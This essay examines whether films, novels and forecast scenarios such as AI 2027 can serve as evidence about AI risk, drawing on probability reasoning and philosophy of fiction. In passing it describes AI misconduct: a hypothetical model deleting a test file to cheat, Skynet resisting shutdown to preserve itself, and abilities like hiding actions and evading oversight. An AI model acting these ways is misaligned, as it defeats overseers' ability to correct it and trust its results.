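# Fiction and Narrative Scenarios as Evidence in Reasoning about AI

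## What stories, scenarios and evidence are, and where they meet in arguments about AI

Writers have used stories to argue about intelligent machines since the 1860s. These stories now include films and novels about artificial intelligence (AI), as well as long accounts of how AI might develop over the next few years. Researchers, journalists and officials cite both when they discuss whether AI systems could escape human control. They disagree about whether invented events can be evidence about real ones.

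In a typical exchange in September 2026, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a colleague put the chance of human extinction above 10%. The columnist Steven Greenhut replied in the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026). The title refers to *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which Skynet, a military computer network, becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Greenhut also mentioned a British report on 1,664 real incidents in which AI systems slipped out of control, and compared it to a scene from the film. Later, the film appears in a list of ways AI might bring about doomsday. The column thus uses *The Terminator* as shorthand for an exaggerated fear, as a description of real events and as an example of how doomsday might happen.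 None of these uses helps a reader decide whether the 1,664 incidents happened as the report describes them.

Other writers have connected fears about AI with fiction. *Scientific American*'s *Don't Fear the Terminator* named Skynet and HAL, the murderous ship's computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and attributed such takeover scenarios to a misunderstanding of AI. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argued that AI companies draw on a long cultural history of tales about intelligent machines to make their warnings believable. Other people bring up a scenario instead of a film, most often *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). It describes AI development over a few years in detail, and in one of its two versions ends with AI systems killing almost everyone.

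### Four kinds of imagined events

Fiction is an account of made-up events that its author does not ask anyone to take as true. Fiction writers have to hold an audience and choose events with that in mind. A scenario is a written account of one possible course of future events, offered as a forecast, a test or a plan. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as a forecast. It calls the scenario a best guess, names predictive accuracy as the goal, and adds that the scenario depicts only one of many possible futures.

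Planners use scenarios differently. They write several deliberately different ones and check whether a given plan would work in each. They don't have to believe that any of the scenarios will happen. Military staffs prepare for wars this way.

A philosopher's thought experiment is different again, because the imagined case doesn't have to be likely. Robert Nozick, for example, imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they liked, and asked whether anyone should plug in for life. The case tests the view that only experiences matter to how well a life goes, and it can do so even if engineers are unlikely to build such a machine.

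People confuse these four things partly because the borders between them are unclear. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) described *AI 2027* in one sentence as both a forecast scenario and rigorously researched science fiction. In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction, not science, and argued that it persuades mostly through narrative technique. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommended reading it as both forecast and fiction.

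The label matters because each kind of text is judged by a different standard. A forecast fails if events turn out otherwise. A set of planning scenarios fails if it omits the course of events that wrecks the plan, and a thought experiment fails if the description of the case already contains the desired answer. *AI 2027* is a forecast by its authors' own account, and it seems fair to judge it as one. Its authors brought in a writer, Scott Alexander, to make the text more engaging. That is no reason to think the forecast wrong, but it may well affect how convincing the forecast feels, which is the part of Marcus's complaint worth taking seriously.

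### What a story can be used to claim

Someone who cites a story in an argument may be claiming that something is possible, that it is probable, or that it would happen in a certain way. For example, a person might cite a story about humans losing control of AI to show that this could happen, that it is likely, or that it would happen through a computer network launching nuclear missiles.

The easiest claim to support with a story is that something is possible. One coherent account may be enough, provided that nothing in it conflicts with what people know about the world. This is harder to judge than it seems, because events that are easy to imagine may still be impossible. Audiences easily follow the plot of *The Terminator*, for example, even though it includes time travel. A claim that something is probable needs more than one coherent account, because that account has to be weighed against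 all the other ways things could go. A claim about how an event would happen needs support for the particular mechanism.

People in these debates often talk past one another because they switch between the claims. A critic points out that no armies of humanoid robots are on the way, which is an objection to one mechanism, and concludes that AI poses no comparable danger. A defender describes a coherent path to disaster and then treats that as evidence that disaster is likely.

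A story's effect on its reader is separate from all three. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that one reason for writing the scenario was that scenarios feel more pressing or real to readers than abstract arguments do. But a skilled writer could presumably produce the same feeling with a scenario that is wrong.

### Evidence and the conjunction rule

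An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the claim is true) ÷ P(observation, if the claim is false)

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% probability that an AI model cheats on programming tests, or odds of 1 to 9. The tester then finds that the model has deleted a test file. If a cheating model would do this 60% of the time and an honest one 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 5 = 12. Multiplying the old odds by 12 gives new odds of 12 to 9, or a probability of about 57%. If an honest model would also delete the file 60% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the tester should stay at 10%, however suspicious the deletion looked.

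Fictional evidence is a made-up event or character that someone uses as if it were an observation of the real world. Nesov, Ravid and steven0461 call this reasoning a fallacy in *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* and trace the phrase to a 2003 talk by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Detailed scenarios raise a different problem because added detail may well make a story sound more convincing, even though it cannot make the story more probable. By the conjunction rule, two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, if A), and since the last factor is at most 1, the product is at most P(A). Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody steals a leading AI model within a year, and a 50% chance that the thief, if there is one, is a foreign government. The chance of a theft by a foreign government is then 15%. Judging the fuller story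 more probable because it sounds more convincing is an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Forecasters who write scenarios know this. Lifland described a tradeoff in which vague statements are more likely to be true, but specific ones give other people something to work with and dispute. Picking the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the scenario too calm. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something drastic happens. The best guess for any single month is that nothing drastic happens, but if the months are independent, the chance of at least one drastic event over three years is about two in three.

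The conjunction rule makes a detailed story improbable, but it does not lower the probability of the broad claim behind it. *AI 2027* had to specify particular goals for its misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Lifland recalled giving those goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If the scenario is wrong about those goals, the AI might have the goals its developers intended, or it might have any number of other unintended ones. Showing that one detailed version is unlikely therefore does not show that misalignment is unlikely.

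### From Butler to Wiener

The English writer Samuel Butler was living in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machine evolution, he published a dialogue on Darwin's theory in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, in late 1862. The following June he sent the paper a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

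The letter is partly a joke, but it contains an argument. Butler observes that machines had developed from the lever to the great steamship of the day faster than any plant or animal could. People keep the machines that serve them well, and he argues that this acts on machines as natural selection acts on living things. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which Butler expects to become for machines what intellect is for humans. He concludes that people will be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably be well looked after. Machines gain the upper hand without a revolt, because more people each day spend their lives tending them.

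Butler made a claim about how machines would take over, and he treated the outcome as nearly certain, calling it only a question of time. His observation about progress was sound. The rest of his argument depends on the analogy, and Butler himself noted its weakest point, which was that machines could not reproduce without human help. His last step is worse. He calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, that proves their servitude has already begun. But people would refuse to smash useful machines whether or not the machines were enslaving them, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and their refusal is almost no evidence of servitude.

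Butler later reworked the letter as "The Book of the Machines", a chapter of his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. When the mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, he referred his audience to *Erewhon*, using a satire as an early forecast. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) recalled Turing's warning during the September dispute.

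The Czech writer Karel Čapek gave the revolt of artificial people its standard form in the play *R.U.R.*, short for "Rossum's Universal Robots", which opened in Prague in 1921. The Nevada State Journal's *Russians at Large* (1922) summarized the plot for American readers. An inventor manufactures artificial people wholesale, somebody makes them a little more like humans, and they band together and wipe out the human race. The word "robot" comes from the play, and Čapek's brother Josef coined it from the Czech *robota*, meaning drudgery.

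Čapek did use the play to make a claim about the world, but it concerned science and industry as they already were. He told a London magazine that the product of the human brain had escaped the control of human hands. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* connects this view with his horror at the mechanical and chemical weapons of the First World War. When London critics, including George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton, discussed the play in public, Čapek objected to how much attention they gave to the robots. He replied that he had been much more interested in men, according to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, an online introduction to the play. Someone who cites *R.U.R.* today as a prediction about AI is using it for a purpose its author disowned at the time.

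Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which began to appear around 1940, nearly reverse Čapek's plot. Engineers build safety rules into every robot, and the trouble comes when the rules conflict in a case nobody foresaw, as in "Runaround" (1942).

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used old tales more carefully than any of these writers. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from a real case, a program that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it. He argued that such machines act faster than people can follow, so people may not understand what is going wrong until it is too late to stop it.

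Wiener used the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water, does not know the spell to stop it and nearly drowns. He paired it with the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" makes the same point more cruelly. A father wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

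This argument still stands without the broom and the talisman. It needs three premises: that the machine carries out its instructions as given, that the instructions leave out something people care about, and that nobody can step in before the damage is done. The tales make literal obedience easy to picture. They support a claim about how a failure would happen, and Wiener did not use them to say how often the premises would hold.

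Wiener relied more heavily on the tales in his later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he appealed to legends and myths as the accumulated common sense of humanity. This comes close to treating them as evidence in their own right, which seems to me too generous a reading of folklore.

This probably gives folklore too much credit. People have little reason to retell a tale in which the wish comes out exactly as intended, so the surviving tales are a poor guide to how often wishes go wrong.

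The psychologist Steven Pinker lists the sorcerer's apprentice among technophobic fantasies, along with Frankenstein and HAL. He objects that AI dystopias project the psychology of a domineering male primate onto intelligence itself, when natural selection produced that psychology in one species and intelligence doesn't require it. This is a reasonable objection to Skynet and to Čapek's robots, but it doesn't apply to the apprentice's broom, which has no ambitions and only fetches water. Answering Wiener would require disputing his premises, and he thought engineers could do something about the premise about human intervention. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric feedback unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree.

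## The argument that a story is not an observation

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave fictional evidence its name in a 2003 talk and set out his case against it in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people answered with *The Terminator*, Asimov's robots or *The Matrix*, a 1999 film in which machines keep people in capsules and feed them a simulated world. He was not trying to reassure people about AI. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

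Yudkowsky accepts that nobody who mentions these films thinks they are true, so the mistake must be a different one. He makes several separate criticisms, and some are stronger than others.

### A story has to pick one outcome

A forecaster can say "I don't know" or spread belief over many outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one, even if the characters don't know it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%, with the other 5% spread over minor outcomes. In a real story, the author would have to pick one weapon.

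One commenter replied that he had once tried writing a story by the rules of a role-playing game. Yudkowsky answered that generating a story at random doesn't help, because readers still don't learn the probabilities. Suppose an analyst thinks the stock market has a 60% chance of rising. If the analyst rolls a ten-sided die, gets a 7 and announces that the market will fall, the audience never learns about the 60%.

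The argument is right about any single story, but less clearly right about a large number of them. Another commenter noted that some Go programs judge a position by playing many random games from it and counting the wins. Stories could work the same way if writers produced each kind of future as often as it was likely to happen, though published novels clearly aren't written that way. An author can also state the odds outside the story, as Lifland did for the AI's goals in *AI 2027*. So the argument is a reason not to infer a probability from a plot, but it doesn't apply to a forecaster who writes a story and separately states how likely it is.

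### The "100-bit proposition"

Yudkowsky next argues that someone who begins by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has jumped to a "100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence needed to make it worth considering.

One bit of evidence is an observation with a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles the odds of a claim. A 100-bit proposition starts at odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, or 1 to 1.3 × 10³⁰. Adding details to a story can make its odds this low. If a story has ten independent yes-or-no details, each with an even chance of being right, the probability that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024. With a hundred such details, it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

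After 98 bits of evidence, the odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and the idea deserves attention. Seven more bits bring the odds to 32 to 1, or about 97%. Becoming nearly sure therefore took 105 bits, and 98 of them went into making the idea worth asking about. A person who takes the idea from a film starts asking about it without having gathered those 98 bits.

The arithmetic is sound, but Yudkowsky doesn't calculate the figure of 100, and it depends on how much of the film one includes. The capsules, the wiring and the simulated city take many more bits to specify than the claim that AI systems take control away from people. skluug, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* mean the broad claim and aren't asking about time-travelling assassins. On this view, *The Terminator* and the serious worry share two premises,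 that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals.

If skluug is right about what people mean, the 100-bit argument and Yudkowsky's related essay "Burdensome Details" count against the plot, but the argument mostly doesn't address the question. The two premises then need their own evidence, and appearing in a popular film isn't evidence for them.

### Letting a film set the terms

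Journalists ask Yudkowsky whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot child, rather than telling him that it will be like one of them. He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. A discussion that starts from *The Matrix* turns to robot armies and who would win. It tends not to reach the variety of minds engineers could build, or how much might depend on how they build the first ones.

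Ball makes much the same complaint from the opposite side. Yudkowsky thinks films make people underrate the danger, while Ball thinks old stories help companies exaggerate it. Ball thinks the right response to AI companies' warnings is to challenge their framing rather than their probabilities, because the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate. Both could be right about how the debate started, but neither complaint shows how dangerous AI is.

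People still have practical reasons to name films. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner observes that real events offer few comparisons for human-level AI, so even experts use vivid fictional ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called the practice lossy compression because asking "you saw *The Matrix*?" is much quicker than explaining a simulated world, but the listener also picks up things the speaker never meant.

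The loss can be large, partly because people misremember the films. Opponents of the *Terminator* comparison often say that the real worry has nothing to do with robots that hate humanity, but skluug points out that the film isn't about such robots either. A character explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat", and in the sequel it fights back when its operators try to shut it down. Its motive is self-preservation, which is close to what many AI researchers worry about. A speaker can therefore name the film with self-preservation in mind while the listener hears a claim about hatred, without either noticing.

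### Precedents that nobody believes in

Yudkowsky notes that people who had seen the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, the date the films give for the nuclear war. Yet when he says "suppose we build a very smart AI", people ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They use the film as a historical case even though they don't believe it happened.

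He thinks the mind forms categories from films in the same way it does from real animals. After seeing three zebras, people know what to expect of a fourth. Similarly, viewers who have seen the Borg, the cold half-machine people of *Star Trek*, expect anyone with a brain implant to be cold, even though they have no observations to base this on.

Yudkowsky's best example is a mistake of his own. During a discussion of whether brain-computer interfaces would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has the most advanced technology of the travellers in the book but still doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware. Then he realized that Vinge had decided to write Blumenthal that way, for reasons that might or might not include Vinge's best forecast, and that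 there was no fact about Blumenthal to argue over.

As evidence that people reason like this, Yudkowsky offers remembered conversations and a brief appeal to priming experiments. One commenter fairly objected that he had estimated neither how common the fallacy is nor how much harm it does. Treating Blumenthal's weakness as a finding about implants is still a mistake, even if hardly anyone makes it.

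### What an author's choice is worth

The Blumenthal example also shows how to handle fiction correctly. People have observed that writers depict robot armies, and that observation has a likelihood ratio like any other, but nobody has observed a robot army attacking people.

Suppose someone gives a 5% probability to robot armies one day attacking humanity. Suppose also that film writers would depict such armies with probability 0.90 in a world where they are coming and 0.85 in a world where they are not. Writers like robot armies in both worlds because audiences do. Then:

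new odds = (5 ÷ 95) × (0.90 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 0.0557

This is a probability of about 5.3%, so the films have changed the belief by a third of a percentage point. The table compares this case with two others, and all its probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Observation | Probability if the armies are coming | Probability if they are not | Likelihood ratio | A 5% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
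| Film writers depict robot armies | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 5.3% |
| Film writers never depict them | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 3.4% |
| An author who chooses by plausibility depicts them | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 13.6% |

With these numbers, we would learn more if films had no robot armies at all than we do from their presence, because we learn little from an event we already expected.

As the third row shows, a story is informative only if the author's choice depends on what is likely. This requires an author who knows something about the subject and bases the plot on that knowledge. Such a story is a kind of testimony, but asking the author for a forecast would be simpler. The testimony is weak because readers seldom know which parts the author meant seriously. If the author chooses only one plot in ten for its plausibility, and otherwise uses robot armies 90% of the time for excitement, the ratio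 drops from 3 to about 1.02.

A large number of stories doesn't help much either. Two careful authors working independently would give a combined ratio of 9 and raise the 5% belief to about 32%. If the second author took the idea from the first, the ratio stays near 3. Science fiction writers constantly borrow from one another, so a hundred films about machine revolts may carry little more information than one.

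In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He says science fiction about AI can provide metaphors for thought experiments but not valid foresight, because it is drama made for popular consumption. This seems right about most films, but it is too strong as a general rule because it would also apply to an author who chose events for their plausibility.

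### Fiction as a source of hypotheses

Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of borrowed stories is the loss of independent thought. He writes that remembered fictions "rush in and do your thinking for you". He supports this with a quotation from the novelist Robert Pirsig, which amused one commenter.

A commenter on the essay counters that people who read no science fiction often assume the future will be the present with jetpacks and silver jumpsuits, because they know of no other version. Someone who has read about a hundred different futures is less likely to mistake one of them for the only possibility. If that is true, the remedy for a single dominant film might be more fiction.

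Defenders of fiction have since distinguished fictional evidence from fictional insight. Evidence changes how probable a hypothesis is, while insight introduces a hypothesis that the reader had never considered and that deserved some probability all along. An ideal reasoner would have no use for insight because it would already have thought of every hypothesis. People can't think of them all, so a novel can save them some work, much as a published proof saves a mathematician from discovering it.

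Asimov's First Law of robotics, for example, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay realized that robots that took this literally would have to lock everyone in padded cells, because ice cream causes heart disease and rock climbing causes falls. Asimov's stories prompted the thought, but anyone can check it by reading the rule, and it would be just as good if he had never written a plot around it.

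This seems to me the right test for an insight: whether it survives once the story is gone.

The distinction is easy to abuse, since a reader can call any vivid impression an insight. *What Insight Literature?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, asks what evidence there is that readers gain insight and not merely the feeling of it, and whether anyone has measured an improvement in, for example, their choices. People can examine a hypothesis from a novel by other means, which they can't do with an unexplained sense of having understood the future.

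Yudkowsky later wrote *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction, and several parables about AI. Some readers found this ironic. Others answered that such fiction gives people examples of better reasoning than they usually find in novels. This answer is consistent with the essay, because a reader can assess a character's reasoning on the page.

The outcome of a plot is not evidence for a claim, because the author chose it. If a character prays and then wins the lottery, the story gives no support to prayer. A story in which someone takes a woodworking class and then builds a table seems fairer, but only because readers already know that classes usually help. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, two machines named Klurl and Trapaucius argue about a planet, and what they find there closely matches Klurl's examples. Klurl's arguments may be good, but the match doesn't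 strengthen them, because Yudkowsky decided what the machines would find.

### "It sounds like science fiction"

The reverse error is to reject a claim because it resembles fiction. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told policymakers in July 2026 not to act on fears of AI that were "science fiction", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). He called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense". TechSpot reported that he said on a podcast earlier that year that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "science fiction narrative", although he also thought it too simplistic to dismiss either side entirely.

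The other side uses the phrase too. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September dispute, told Fox News that AI was "basically out of science fiction" as a reason for countries to cooperate on controlling it. The Daily Wire quoted the remark in an article about AI hysteria. Huang and Coxon draw opposite conclusions from the same resemblance, as one would expect if the resemblance provides almost no information.

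A claim's appearance in films would count against it only if writers depicted false futures more readily than true ones. Swapping the earlier numbers, so that writers depict robot armies with probability 0.85 if the armies are coming and 0.90 if they are not, lowers a 5% belief to 4.7%. Most detailed futures never arrive, whether or not anyone has filmed them. The low starting probability already accounts for that, so lowering it again because there is a film would count the same fact twice.

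*Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, a short online post, uses examples to answer people who dismiss worries about AI as science fiction. In the 1958 story "Thing of Beauty", a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition and wins. In 2022, an image made with Midjourney won a blue ribbon at the Colorado State Fair. In a 1953 comic, robots discriminate by the color of their casing, and in a 1958 Asimov story, officials put a man under house arrest because a computer predicts a murder. People who worry about biased algorithms and predictive policing can't consistently reject other worries because they appeared in fiction first.

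These examples show that an idea can appear in science fiction and still come true. But they were picked because they came true, so they don't show that science fiction is a good guide. Faster-than-light ships and antigravity have appeared in it at least as often, and neither exists.

A commenter on the post made a more careful version of the dismissal, arguing that there is no clear sign of an AI catastrophe and no obvious path to one through well-understood phenomena. The stories depend on other inventions, such as nanotechnology, that also exist only in fiction. The commenter concluded that anyone who still sees the threat as imminent has most likely taken fiction as a guide.

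This is a respectable argument, but most of it is about the world and would work just as well if nobody had ever made a film about AI. The last step is about where a belief came from, and its effect is limited. If *The Terminator* raised someone's estimate from 5% to 30%, pointing this out gives them a reason to go back to about 5%, not to zero. It gives no reason to change the estimate to someone who got it from Wiener's premises. Fiction did come first, since Butler and Čapek wrote before Turing and Wiener, but Turing and Wiener gave reasons that people can examine separately from the fiction.

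The more serious critics do more than point out a resemblance to fiction. Grba faults the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work for its science-fictional tropes, but he also objects that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would arise, an objection that would be fair even if the work had no such tropes. In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, Timothy B. Lee asks whether devices that writers use to make stories coherent fit real machine learning.

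*Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down the investor Marc Andreessen's case in a similar way. Andreessen holds that claims about AI destroying humanity lack testable hypotheses and contradict themselves by imagining a system able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following could derail it. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because a system can be very capable and still have the wrong instructions, as Wiener's bottle factory did. The demand for testable hypotheses is harder to dismiss, and a film can't meet it.

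Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgment that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The same article notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Those cases make "no clear sign" harder to maintain, though they are still far from a catastrophe. Researchers can test AI systems for each of the missing abilities, and those observations would move a 5% belief much further than another film could.

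## Whether fiction can give knowledge: the philosophical positions

In a broader version of this dispute, philosophers of art debate whether readers can learn anything about the real world from fiction. "Cognitivism" is the view that readers can. Most of the examples in this debate are realist novels about kinds of people and situations that readers already know. Stories about AI are a harder case, because no reader has encountered the machines in them.

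Asimov's "Runaround" (1942) is a good test for both sides because a reader might claim to learn several different things from it. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the Sun. Donovan sends a robot named Speedy to fetch some from a pool. Hours later, Speedy is circling the pool and quoting Gilbert and Sullivan.

The cause is a conflict between two of Asimov's laws of robotics. The Second Law makes robots obey orders, and the Third makes them protect themselves. Donovan gave the order casually, so it has little force, while the manufacturer strengthened the Third Law in Speedy because the robot was expensive. Speedy follows the order until it gets close to the pool, where gas that corrodes iron makes self-protection the stronger motive, so it circles at the distance where the two balance. Powell ends the deadlock by risking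 his own life, because the First Law, which protects humans, outweighs both.

### Stolnitz and the charge of triviality

Jerome Stolnitz made the best-known case against cognitivism in "On the Cognitive Triviality of Art" (1992). Scientists and historians, he argues, have methods for reaching truths that hardly anyone disputes, such as the inverse square law and the date of Caesar's assassination. He finds no comparable method in art, and he notes that people often speak of artistic truth but seldom of artistic knowledge.

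He then tries to extract a truth from *Pride and Prejudice*, and Vidmar (2019) goes through the attempt step by step in *Literature and Truth*. His first candidate is that pride and prejudice keep apart two attractive people in Hertfordshire, but this only summarizes the plot. If he leaves out Hertfordshire, he gets a claim about real people, but nothing supports it, because the events in the novel never happened. A reader also can't tell whether the claim covers all proud people, most of them or a few. Besides, most adults have already learned it from experience.

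Stolnitz also complains that nobody in the arts confirms anything. No one feels a need to settle which of two contradictory novels is right. When a novelist does get something right, as Dickens did about the slowness of the Court of Chancery, people could have known it before the novel appeared.

All of this applies to Asimov's "Runaround", whose lesson might be that conflicting instructions can leave a machine stuck. Asimov had observed no robots, the story doesn't show how many machines would behave this way, and another author could write a robot that resolves the conflict immediately.

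Vidmar replies that novels offer hypotheses. *Madame Bovary* gives readers an idea of what an unhappily married woman might do, and they can use it to make sense of people without supposing that every such woman has affairs. Vidmar also separates two complaints that Stolnitz treats as one, that readers already know what is in a novel and that they could have learned it elsewhere. The first would be true only if every reader already knew everything in the book. The second does not show that readers learn nothing from novels, since someone whose sister tells them there is no milk in the fridge has learned something, even though they could have looked for themselves.

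This answers the charge of triviality better than the charge about confirmation. A hypothesis from a novel still needs testing elsewhere, which is close to Stolnitz's point. But it needn't be banal, since presumably few readers of a 1942 magazine had wondered what a machine would do with two rules of different strength.

### Lamarque and Olsen on what critics care about

Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen accept in *Truth, Fiction, and Literature* (1994) that people may learn things from novels, but they deny that truth is what makes a novel good literature.

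They point to how critics work. In *Imagining and Knowing*, a review of Gregory Currie's 2020 book of the same name, Lamarque gives the example of a work whose theme is "hope springs eternal". A critic asks how the theme emerges from the details of the work and what it adds to them. If another work has the theme "hopelessness prevails", the critic sees no contradiction to resolve and doesn't look up psychological research on hope before deciding which work is better. If critics can judge literature properly without finding out whether its themes are true, they aren't judging its truth.

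Currie calls this view extremely implausible and holds that truth contributes to literary value. Vidmar adds that critics often fault popular novels for unconvincing psychology and oversimplified accounts of society, which looks like a complaint about accuracy. Lamarque replies that critics who praise an author's psychological truthfulness rarely argue for that judgment. Currie concedes that such praise often indicates only that the work has a vivid effect.

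Both sides may be partly right, since a glaring mistake about people can spoil a novel even if nobody checks whether its theme is true. But if Lamarque is right that critics don't check whether a work is true, then readers who want to learn from fiction can't treat a work's literary reputation as a sign that it is accurate. A critic could admire how Asimov develops the theme of obedience without having any opinion on whether what he says about robots is true.

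### Currie's demand for evidence

*Book Symposium* sums up Currie's complaint in *Imagining and Knowing*: philosophers and literary theorists have made ambitious claims about learning from fiction that needed empirical support, and they would have had trouble finding any. Currie does not deny that people sometimes learn from fiction, or claim that fiction is worthless.

Currie begins by distinguishing imagining from believing. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while what a reader imagines only has to fit the text. A reader who draws a belief about the world from the text therefore needs a reason to think the text matches the world, and a feeling of insight isn't enough. Currie even suggests that readers may only pretend to learn from a story, much as they pretend that its characters exist.

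He also thinks fiction could make people worse at understanding each other. A novelist can state what a character thinks, so readers get used to a certainty about other minds that they never have in life, and may become overconfident.

Another review of the book, Kjeldgaard-Christiansen's *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), draws attention to a double standard that Currie describes. People rightly ask for evidence when critics say that some kind of fiction misleads its audience, but they seldom ask for it when others praise fiction for its insights. In the debate over AI, those who say that *The Terminator* has misled the public need evidence, and so do those who credit fiction with insights about AI.

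Brian Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction*, objects that Currie holds fiction to a standard of reliability that science doesn't meet either. Boyd says science aims at bold, imaginative discoveries, which often overturn ideas that seemed secure and may later be overturned themselves. This fairly describes how scientists come up with theories, but scientists then test those theories. The comparison therefore supports reading fiction for ideas, but gives little reason to believe what is in it.

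Lamarque, who is sympathetic to Currie, points out that Currie's case is less empirical than it looks. Currie separates imagining sharply from belief and argues that audiences feel only "quasi-pity" for a tragic hero. These claims make learning from fiction look doubtful before he considers any experiment. The experiments have had mixed results so far.

The demand for evidence is strongest where the supposed benefit is a skill or a lasting change in the reader, such as greater empathy. It is weaker where readers can check for themselves what they have learned. For example, they can judge whether a piece of reasoning in a story is valid without an experiment on readers.

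### Facts from a reliable author

Ordinary facts are the simplest kind of thing to learn from fiction. Friend (2006), in *Narrating the Truth (More or Less)*, uses Gore Vidal's historical novel *Lincoln* as her example. People get most of their beliefs from what others tell them and rarely check the evidence, but Friend argues that such beliefs still count as knowledge if they are true and come from a reliable process. Vidal used a researcher to correct mistakes, consulted a Lincoln scholar and listed in an afterword what he had made up, so a reader who knows how he worked can learn history from the novel.

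Friend thinks the novel may even teach better than a textbook. Vidal shows Lincoln through the eyes of people who admired, loved or hated him, and readers have to work out for themselves what he was like. Psychologists have found that people remember more when they draw such inferences themselves. But an absorbing story also makes readers less critical. An unwary reader of *Lincoln* may believe Vidal's invented account of the youth of David Herold, one of the assassination conspirators, while a wary reader may reject the true detail that Lincoln took a laxative called Blue Mass.

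Stokke (2025), in *Fiction as a defeater*, argues that learning from fiction differs from ordinary learning from testimony. Novelists make so many things up that a claim's appearance in a novel is a defeater, a consideration that takes away a reader's justification for believing it. Ordinary testimony has no such built-in defeater, because the mere fact that a person has told you something is no reason to doubt it. For example, A. S. Byatt writes in her novel *The Children's Book* that the Fabian Society branched out of another group in 1884. This is true, and Byatt wrote it because the historical evidence supports it. Stokke argues that a reader who knows nothing else about the matter still isn't justified in believing it. The reader needs some further reason, such as knowing that the Fabians existed and that Byatt wrote a carefully researched historical novel.

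Friend and Stokke disagree less than they seem to. Friend accepts that "I read it in a novel" is a poor justification and that "I read it in Vidal's *Lincoln*" is a good one, but she knows the second is good only because she looked into Vidal's methods. Stokke would call that research the further reason. In *Believing in Stories*, Friend (2014) reports psychological studies suggesting that readers don't usually take such care.

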